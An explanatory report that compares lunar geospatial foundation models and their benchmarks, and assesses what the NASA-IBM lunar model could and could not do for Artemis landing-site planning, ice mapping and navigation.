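For regional prospecting between 70°S and 70°N, LunarFM is the easiest to start with because its embeddings are ready to use. Moonstone is better for mineral data or detail within a 15-kilometre tile. Both models take gravity, temperature and radar as maps, whereas the NASA-IBM model reduces each such layer to one average per tile and so loses most of the variation a prospector would look for.

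The NASA-IBM model is the only one of the four with published results for finding metre-scale features. A ten-metre pit is less than a tenth of a pixel wide in LunarFM's input and smaller still in Moonstone's. Sander and colleagues' model uses the sharpest images, but it reconstructs terrain and doesn't mark craters. SwinV2-B, the ordinary image model that tied with NASA and IBM's, is also worth considering for someone who only wants to find small craters.

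The NASA-IBM model is also better suited to new photographs, because NASA and IBM used individual images that have their own shadows, as a new image from orbit does. LunarFM and Moonstone use finished mosaics, in which each place appears once. Much of the brightness data in them has been corrected to standard lighting, which helps with comparing minerals.

Only NASA and IBM have published a score for polar ice, and it measures how closely their model agrees with a formula. LunarFM doesn't cover the poles. Moonstone does, but Prasad and Mazumder warn that most of its data are sparse beyond 70 degrees latitude.

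### Why the scores can't be compared

Moonstone's score of 0.768 for craters isn't directly comparable with the NASA-IBM model's 0.258, because the tasks were different. Moonstone was scored on marking the area of craters over ten kilometres wide, while the NASA-IBM model was scored on drawing a separate box around every catalogued crater, typically 1.7 kilometres wide.

A model that finds no craters would also score differently on the two measures. If craters cover 20% of the test area, its blank map would have an overlap score of 0 for craters and 0.8 for the background, which average to an mIoU of 0.4. In the NASA-IBM test, it would score 0.

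The volcanic tests are even less alike. Moonstone scored 0.936 for separating lava plains from highlands, both of which are large areas that differ clearly in brightness. The NASA-IBM model scored 0.571 for outlining irregular mare patches, in a test where a whole image covers about as much ground as one Moonstone pixel.

Even LunarFM and Moonstone, which both predict 49 geologic units, aren't directly comparable. Moonstone's squares are four times as wide in degrees as LunarFM's tiles, and Prasad and Mazumder assigned them to training or testing at random. A test square could therefore have training squares on every side, which makes its geology easier to predict. LunarFM's test tiles came from bands separate from those used for training.

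Comparing all the models on SomBench's tests wouldn't be fair either, because Moonstone's pretraining covered the zones that Patil and colleagues set aside for testing, and LunarFM's diagonal training bands almost certainly cross them. Researchers would first have to pretrain both models again without those zones. Repeating Moonstone's pretraining would take little compute, since it originally took about 40 GPU-hours, compared with 1,100 for the NASA-IBM model's final run.

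Geology would suit a shared test, since all three datasets include a version of the Geological Survey's map. The teams would need to agree on the size of the squares and on the list of ground types, which has 43 entries in SomBench's version instead of 49.

### Which model was first?

Several groups have claimed to be first, but most of the claims depend on a qualifying word. In September 2024, Mansfield reported in *Researchers advance AI Models for Lunar science* (2024) that Chinese scientists had introduced the "world's first professional multimodal large language model" for lunar science. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Geochemistry developed it with Alibaba Cloud. It is a language model, unlike the four systems compared here.

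Sander and colleagues called their model a foundation model in May 2025, eight months before Trillium Technologies announced LunarFM in *Talking to the Moon* (2026) as the "World's First Multimodal Foundation Model for Lunar Exploration and Resources". LunarFM has a stronger claim to be the first general-purpose model to combine data from several instruments, because Sander and colleagues derived all their maps from one camera's images and a coarse elevation map. Girona-Mata, Goski and colleagues made roughly that narrower claim in *LunarFM*, a workshop abstract with the same main title as the paper that followed in July. The July paper's abstract no longer uses the word "first".

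The NASA-IBM team used similar language during development. *From Orbits to Insights*, an undated progress report, refers to "this first lunar FM", though this may only mean the first model in NASA's planned series for planetary science.

IBM Research now calls the released model the first to combine different modalities, viewing angles and spatial scales. This is true relative to the other three models, because LunarFM and Moonstone use no metre-scale images and Sander and colleagues' 2025 model uses no regional ones.

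The claims about datasets are more doubtful. Prasad and Mazumder described Moonstone in July as the first benchmark for multimodal foundation models of the Moon, and it came out two months before SomBench. According to The Next Web, NASA and IBM describe theirs as the first unified lunar dataset ready for machine learning, but Moonstone and LunarFM both came with such datasets in July. Fraccaro and colleagues' claim that SomBench is the largest is easier to defend, since it takes up at least 42 terabytes, compared with about 115 gigabytes for Moonstone's training data.

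## What could Artemis planners use it for, and what is it not ready for?

Planners could already use the lunar model to draft crater maps of places they are considering, as long as someone checks the drafts. It isn't ready to certify that a spot is safe to land on, or to guide astronauts through dark craters. Planners don't need the model for slope, sunlight or radio contact with Earth, because they have methods that work these out directly from elevation maps.

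### Where Artemis stands

NASA (2026) plans to send the next Artemis crew, the four astronauts of Artemis III, into low Earth orbit in 2027 to test systems for later Moon landings. ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo's urgency to build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026) puts the flight in the summer and says the crew will practise docking with landers from Blue Origin and SpaceX. In 2028, Artemis IV is due to make the first crewed Moon landing since 1972. In October, NASA had not yet chosen which company's lander it would use.

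In March 2026 NASA also announced a base near the south pole. NASA's *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026) divides the work into three phases with 21, 24 and 28 landings. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA outlines nearly $1 billion investment into initial Moon Base missions* (2026), the first phase lasts until 2029 and delivers only about four tonnes of cargo. One goal of this phase is to establish "ground truth" for landing sites, which means checking orbiters' observations on the surface.

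The table lists the most relevant flights. Several of the dates come from Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026), which described all its launch dates as targets in mid-November.

| Mission | Plan | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Griffin-1 | A lander carries ten payloads, including a test rover, to Nobile crater | Late 2026 |
| Blue Moon Mark 1 | The first of Blue Origin's cargo landers | 2027 |
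| Artemis III | Astronauts practise docking in Earth orbit | Summer 2027 |
| MoonFall | Hopping drones photograph possible base sites | 2028 |
| Artemis IV | The first crewed landing since Apollo | 2028 |
| PROMISE | A nuclear-powered rover drills for ice | Late 2028 |

These targets can change. In May, for example, NASA expected Blue Moon to fly first, in autumn 2026. Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin's moon landers* (2026) later reported that NASA was looking for another rocket to launch the lander after Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded. Griffin-1, which Voyager Technologies acquired when it bought Astrobotic in July, is now due to fly next.

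Planners therefore have some time before the crewed landing, and many more landings to prepare for than Apollo's six. Software that speeds up early mapping could be useful even if people still made every final decision.

### How NASA chooses where to land

In 2022 NASA named 13 regions near the south pole where Artemis III might land, and in October 2024 it cut the list to nine. They include Mons Mouton, the Malapert Massif, Haworth and two areas on the rim of Nobile crater. Scientific American's *NASA Unveils Candidate Landing Sites for Artemis Astronauts* described each region as about 15 by 15 kilometres. A landing site within a region has a radius of about 100 metres.

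Artemis III no longer needs a landing site, and *Artemis III Site Selection Update*, by George, Rubio and colleagues, describes the list of nine candidate regions as specific to that mission. Artemis IV and later flights are expected to reach more of the polar region, according to the paper, and NASA said in 2024 that it would keep surveying ground beyond the nine. The list is therefore a better guide to how NASA judges a site than to where the first crew will land.

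**Terrain.** George and colleagues looked for regions with enough gently sloping ground to land safely and to move the site away from craters, blocks and rough terrain. Their abstract doesn't give numerical limits, but a study of a robotic landing site far from the pole offers a rough guide. In *Morphometric Properties of the CP-21 Landing Site on the Moon*, Williams, Valencia and colleagues (2026) flagged ground that sloped by more than five degrees or had a ruggedness (a measure of how much the height changes between neighbouring points) above 0.4 metres.

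A slope also depends on the distance over which it is measured. A one-metre drop across two metres of ground is a slope of about 27 degrees, but the same drop averaged over a 60-metre pixel is a slope of about one degree. For this reason, Bertone, McKenna and colleagues (2026) mapped slopes over several distances in *Enhanced Topography Models for Selected Lunar South Pole Regions with Shape-from-Shading*. Barker, who co-led the lunar model, also worked on those maps.

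The crew needs sunlight for the whole stay, which George and colleagues put at about six days for the landing they were planning. Near the pole, a hill many kilometres away can block the Sun. Lighting also changes strongly with the seasons, and the pattern shifts by two or three weeks each year, so a launch delay can make a good site unsuitable. The base will need sunlight for much longer if it relies on solar panels.

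**Communication.** If the lander talks directly to Earth, the Earth has to be above the local horizon. A relay satellite would loosen this limit.

All of these conditions must be met at once, and the spacecraft must be in the right positions. George and colleagues found that a single region offers only a few suitable launch dates a year, so NASA has to keep several regions available. Within those limits, scientists can argue for the areas they most want to study. Brad Jolliff, a lunar scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, said in WashU's *NASA Provides Update on Artemis III Moon Landing Regions* that science was "just one of many considerations" and that safety and access were key.

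Ice is part of the scientific case for a landing site, and it matters more for a base than for a short visit. NASA expects to drive its crew vehicles up to about 10 kilometres on a mission, so a site doesn't have to be on top of the ice, but it should be within driving distance of a good place to look for it.

#### What a real site study involves

Assessing a single landing site takes a lot of work. In *VIPER site analysis*, Beyer, Shirley and colleagues (2025) studied the landing area for VIPER, a rover designed to look for ice. They built terrain models from overlapping and shaded images, then used the terrain to calculate where the Sun and Earth would be visible. They also calculated temperatures and the depth at which ice would be stable, looked for boulders, and estimated the ages of craters.

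SomBench has data from five of the eight instruments they drew on. It lacks data from the high-resolution camera on India's Chandrayaan-2, the mineral mapper on Chandrayaan-1, and ShadowCam, a camera on Korea's Danuri orbiter that can photograph ground in permanent shadow. The data from the two cameras would matter a great deal to someone planning a polar landing.

The maps differ in resolution. Heldmann and colleagues show the rover's main work area both as a NAC photograph with one-metre pixels and as a temperature map with 240-metre pixels. The photograph covers the area with 20 million pixels, and the temperature map covers it with about 350. Planners can look for dangerous pits in the photograph and use the temperature map to compare hillsides.

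The next table sets the lunar model against these steps.

| What planners need | How they get it now | What the lunar model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Slope and roughness | Terrain models | Very little, because ordinary software calculates both |
| Craters | Sharp images and terrain models | A draft map for people to correct |
| Boulders | The sharpest images available | Nothing that its developers have tested |
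| Sunlight and view of Earth | Horizon calculations | Nothing that its developers have tested |
| Temperature | Orbital measurements and heat models | Possibly a faster estimate of fine detail |
| Likely ice | Heat models and expert formulas | A close copy of one formula's map |

### Drafting crater maps

Crater mapping is the most practical use. Covering a region 15 kilometres square would take about 3,400 of the small images used in the metre-scale crater test. If each had roughly 130 craters, as the hand-labelled images did, the region would have about 450,000. This estimate is rough because polar ground may have more or fewer craters and some of the labelled images were coarser. Even so, marking that many by hand in each of nine regions would be too much work just to decide which ones deserve a closer look.

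The lunar model could find many of them and let people concentrate on places that seem smooth enough for a lander. An error would do limited harm, because a geologist would examine the chosen places again. SwinV2-B could do the job about as well, judging by the scores.

Either model would first need testing in polar light, which neither crater test covered. The long shadows near the poles can hide a small crater or make a bump look like a crater rim.

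NASA's *Artemis Geospatial Data Team Capabilities* explains that planners need images taken under different lighting to build a complete map, because ground that is in shadow in one image may be lit in another. A team could run the lunar model on each image and combine the craters it finds. The model's information about the Sun's position might help, though no one has measured how much.

Combining the results would also require well-aligned images. Most NAC images can be tens of metres out of place. If two images placed the same ten-metre crater 30 metres apart, it would appear twice on the combined map. USGS's *2023 Gap Products*, a draft list of maps that explorers still need, calls for south polar NAC mosaics whose images have been tied to common positions, and notes that some are already available. Running the model on those would avoid much of the problem, because its crater boxes take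 their positions from the image. The model handles latitude and longitude poorly, which affects the maps it generates but wouldn't move the boxes.

The VIPER site would make a good first trial because it is close to the pole and Beyer and colleagues have already studied its craters. Researchers could run the lunar model and SwinV2-B there without further training and compare the results with the experts' maps. It would also be worth timing one geologist who corrects the model's draft and another who starts with a blank map, because a detector with many false alarms might save no time.

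Once a base exists, planners could use the same approach to look for new craters around it. This would be easier than searching the whole Moon, because they would have a checked list of the old craters nearby. They could apply the model after each of the dozens of planned landings, although the lander's exhaust might alter the ground in ways that don't look like a crater.

### Ranking places for ice

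The ice map is fine enough to compare parts of a landing region but too coarse for choosing the landing spot. Each cell is 240 metres across, so a region has about 3,900 cells. A landing site with a radius of 100 metres covers little more than half the area of one cell, so the whole site might have the same ice score even if one side were flat and the other had a pit.

The lunar model's natural use is deciding which craters a rover should visit. But a planner who wants the formula's ranking can use the formula's map instead of the model's copy of it.

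The model could become more useful once rovers send back measurements. VIPER is due to drill around Mons Mouton, and PROMISE is due to follow it to the south polar region in late 2028. Jspace News reports that PROMISE will drill about a metre down during an 18-month mission, and that nuclear power should let it work inside permanently shadowed ground. VIPER's main work area is high and sunny, so PROMISE could test the shadowed ground that VIPER leaves out.

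Scientists could then fine-tune the lunar model on results from one rover and see whether it predicted what the other found. Two rovers would still provide very few drill holes compared with the 108 fully scored maps in the ice test. A simpler statistical model might do better with so little data, so researchers should try one before assuming they need a foundation model.

PROMISE will probably come too late to help with the first crewed landing, since it is due to launch near the end of the year in which Artemis IV is supposed to land. It could be more useful for the later phases of the base, because NASA wants to know where the ice is before building equipment to extract it.

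### Sharper temperature maps

IBM Research suggests using AI to make a sharper temperature map. Planners could use it to look for cold ground, which may hold ice, and for milder spots, which would be easier on equipment. But the sharpest temperature layers in SomBench have 240-metre pixels, far too coarse to show the metre-scale temperature differences that the Chandrayaan-3 lander found.

The idea is physically sound because the shape of the ground affects how much sunlight it receives, and therefore its temperature. The terrain maps are also much sharper than the temperature maps. Scientists already use this relationship in heat models, but these take a lot of computing. IBM Research proposes that AI could produce a quick map and pick out places "to study further with simulation." Scientists would then run the heat models only where accuracy matters.

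Fraccaro and colleagues haven't tested whether the model can improve a temperature map. The ice test used one only as an input.

A team could run a first test fairly easily:

1. Blur a 240-metre temperature map until its pixels are about a kilometre wide.
2. Give the model the blurred map and a sharp terrain map.
3. Fine-tune it to recover the original temperatures.
4. Test it in a different area, against a heat model and against simple smoothing.

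Mapping temperature in finer detail than 240 metres per pixel would be harder. A map with 20-metre pixels, to match the sharpest laser elevation maps in SomBench, needs 144 temperatures for every one in the 240-metre map. SomBench has no orbital map to check them against, so the training examples would have to come from heat models. The lunar model would then be learning to reproduce a simulation, much as it reproduces the formula in the ice test. It might be fast but still repeat the simulation's mistakes, such as errors in how well the soil conducts heat.

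Planners could accept some error if they used the quick map only to choose places for proper simulation. But they would need to know how often it missed a good place, because they might never re-examine a place it ruled out.

### Could it help astronauts "navigate shadowed craters"?

IBM Research uses these words in the subheading of its article, but neither the article nor Fraccaro and colleagues describe a navigation test. Later in the article, Bernabé-Moreno hopes more modestly that the model will help astronauts find their way around "before heading into space." Planning a lunar route before launch is a reasonable goal, and it is much easier than guiding someone across the Moon's surface.

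Even route planning needs more than crater positions. According to a list from NASA's geospatial team, a rover's path depends on its speed, power consumption and wheel width, the slopes it can manage, and how much darkness it can tolerate. The lunar model provides none of these, but a crater map could be one layer in the planning software.

The released model is especially poorly suited to permanently shadowed craters, because the WAC and NAC record little there. When Patil and colleagues drew their general sample of NAC images for SomBench, they also removed any taken with the Sun below the horizon. This was sensible for a dataset about visible features, but a model can learn little about unlit terrain from that sample.

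Lasers and radar do work there, but the laser elevation maps in SomBench have pixels at least 20 metres wide and the radar maps have 90-metre pixels, so a ten-metre pit would not show up in either. The ice map's cells are larger still, and its scores don't measure whether a person or a rover could cross the ground.

Planners would also take a risk if they used the model to fill in what the cameras can't see. It can generate an elevation map from a photograph, and the map may look convincing even where the photograph is black. A user couldn't tell from the map whether a smooth crater floor was a measurement or a guess. Fraccaro and colleagues already warn people not to use generated maps as scientific data, and that warning is especially important when planning a route into a dark crater.

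The lunar model could not help astronauts navigate during the mission itself, because it cannot reliably determine position. NASA's guide instead includes navigation and timing satellites among its goals for the first phase of the base.

ShadowCam offers a more promising way to make IBM's statement true. Beyer and colleagues used its images to study shadowed places that VIPER might explore. A team could add an input layer for these images, as Fraccaro and colleagues added layers for the ice test, then label some craters and fine-tune the lunar model. The model would have to learn a different kind of picture. The faint light in a shadowed crater comes from the surrounding slopes instead of from one direction, so the Sun angles that the model now receives would be much less informative.

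### Clearing a site for landing

A draft crater map from the model can help planners select safe landing sites, but the published tests don't come close to showing that someone could rely on the model to declare a site safe. The publicity encourages people to connect the model with landing safety. CTV News, for example, reported that it can help researchers map craters "to select safe landing sites".

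Average precision is the wrong measure for a lander team, which cares far more about missed craters than false alarms because it could lose the lander by missing a pit, but only some usable ground by flagging a safe spot. The team would need to know what share of craters above a dangerous size the model finds on polar terrain at a fixed confidence setting, which Fraccaro and colleagues don't report.

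Even a very good detector would leave some risk. Suppose a site has 20 dangerous craters and the detector finds each one with a probability of 95%. If the misses are independent, the chance that it finds all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

It would therefore miss at least one crater at almost two-thirds of such sites. A careful person might miss one too, which is a good reason to compare several methods.

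Position errors matter more for checking a landing site than for choosing a region. If an image is 30 metres out of place, about 19% of the area mapped for a site with a radius of 100 metres would lie outside the real site, and an equal area of the real site would go unchecked. Planners can reduce the error by using corrected images, but they would need to find out how much remains before trusting the edge of an area mapped as safe.

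The model's four tests also don't cover boulders, and a half-metre rock is smaller than a pixel in a typical NAC image. Training on more images of the same kind might help the model recognise faint patterns, but the model still couldn't reliably detect a rock that the camera didn't resolve.

NASA wants systems that recognise dangerous ground in real time during the final approach, even in shadow. The lunar model was trained on orbiter images at two fairly steady scales. As a lander descends, the scale of its images keeps changing, its engines may raise dust, and its computer has to respond quickly. Fraccaro and colleagues haven't tested the model under any of those conditions, and a smaller network trained on descent images would be a more obvious choice.

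Sharper images may do more for landing safety than a better model of the existing ones. In *A giant leap in orbital imagery is what we need* on jatan.space, the space writer Jatan Mehta argues that planners chose most of this century's landing sites from Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter images, but that the coming polar missions need sharper ones. If a new orbiter supplied them, the lunar model could be a starting point for mapping them. Its users would have to fine-tune it again and repeat the crater test at the new scale, adding boulders and polar lighting.
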